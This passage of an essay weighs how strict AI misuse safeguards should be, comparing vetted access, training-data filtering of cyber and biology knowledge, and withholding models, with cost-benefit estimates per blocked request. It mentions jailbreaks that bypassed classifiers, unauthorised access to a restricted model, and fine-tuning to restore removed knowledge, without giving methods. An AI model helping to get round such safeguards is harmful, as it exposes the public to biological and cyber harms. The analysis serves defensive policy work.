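A developer can also get closer to zero successful attacks by limiting who can use the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave in April 2026 to 12 launch partners and then to about 40 more organisations. They could use its full hacking ability without a classifier that could make mistakes, and the general public couldn't attack the model because it had no access.

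But each organisation with access adds to the chance of a leak, just as each attempt adds to the chance of a successful attack. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance a year of letting in an unauthorised person. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. Anthropic later proposed adding 111 organisations, which the government approved. The company then reportedly added about 50 more, which damaged officials' trust in it. By then, according to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised outsiders had already reached the restricted model in April using information from a data breach.

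A leaked account does less damage than a public jailbreak because the developer can close the account and knows which customer to ask about the leak. The larger drawback of limiting access to a list of vetted customers is that it can exclude people who need it. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may need the best defensive tools as much as a bank does, but be less able to pass the vetting.

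Vetting can still work better than one rule for everyone. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.1 through separate programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists. Each programme relaxes the safeguards in its own field and keeps the others, so a vetted virologist doesn't also get unrestricted help with hacking. The strict classifier then applies to unvetted users, few of whom need advanced virology for their work. In the early months, though, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and the biology programme had just enrolled its first participants.

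### Removing the knowledge

If a model never learned something dangerous, a jailbreak can't extract it. Moonshot tried this approach by removing material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

Hacking is probably a hard case because it depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can work out how a program works can often find ways to break it, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model for programming.

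Biology depends more on specific facts, and the results there are better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of dangerous text. This is far more resistance than trained refusals offer, and filtering works even on a model that anyone can download.

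But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so an attacker with the right scientific papers could supply what was missing from the training data. These models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one may be able to infer more of the missing information. Anthropic's Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Filtering may therefore be more reliable at keeping a model from learning known methods than at keeping it from devising new ones.

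### Not releasing the model

Withholding a model altogether prevents every jailbreak by outside customers, though not theft of the weights or misuse by staff. The June suspension showed some of the harm this can do. Businesses and researchers lost a tool they had started to rely on, and a British member of parliament said that hospitals had been using it too. The order also covered Mythos 5, so the defenders Anthropic had vetted lost access to that model, even though Amazon's report was about bypassing safeguards that those defenders didn't need to bypass.

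As with attack cost, the public benefit of keeping Fable 5 off the market depends on what other models can do. If other models could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report, keeping Fable 5 off the market did almost nothing to hide those flaws.

A developer can also withhold one ability instead of the whole model. Anthropic estimates that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It instead released the model with biology mostly blocked, so programmers could use it immediately while biologists had to wait.

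### Which standard suits which harm

The choice depends on how much a further reduction in successful attacks is worth. Suppose a stricter classifier blocks an extra million harmless requests a day, or 365 million a year. If the classifier lowers the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill a million people from 0.1% to 0.01%, it saves an average of 900 lives a year. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so the benefit is about $32 per blocked request. That is probably more than most people lose when a slightly weaker model answers the blocked request instead.

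Suppose the same classifier instead lowers the chance of one cyberattack that would do $100 million in damage, by the same amount. The benefit is $90,000 a year, or about a fortieth of a cent per blocked request, which doesn't justify losing even a few seconds of a programmer's time. If the classifier prevented 100 such attacks a year, it would be worth about $27 per request. But a high attack cost already works well against harms this frequent, because each increase in cost prevents some of the attacks and each attack that still succeeds does limited damage.

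A high cost is the better standard for fraud, ordinary extortion and the search for software flaws, because most of these attackers want a profit, their victims can usually recover, and defenders need the same abilities. A high cost is also defensible for known biological agents when the likely attacker is a novice who would need months of help, since the developer has time to notice and respond.

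Aiming for almost no successful attacks is defensible when attackers want help creating a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic. One success could kill millions, the most dangerous attackers may have large budgets, and few members of the public need this kind of help. A developer should pursue this goal mainly by giving access only to vetted researchers and filtering the training data, because no classifier has been shown to keep the attack success rate anywhere near one in a billion.

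The choice is harder for attacks on power grids or the financial system. A single success could be catastrophic, but the people who protect those systems need a model that can find the same weaknesses attackers look for. Fable 5.1's rules are a reasonable compromise. They let anyone look for flaws but block the general public from using the model to build exploits, and Anthropic plans to open its Mythos models to more vetted defenders. A standard of almost no successful attacks could sensibly apply to building exploits, as long as it counts only bypasses that give attackers a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's shutdown would not have counted.
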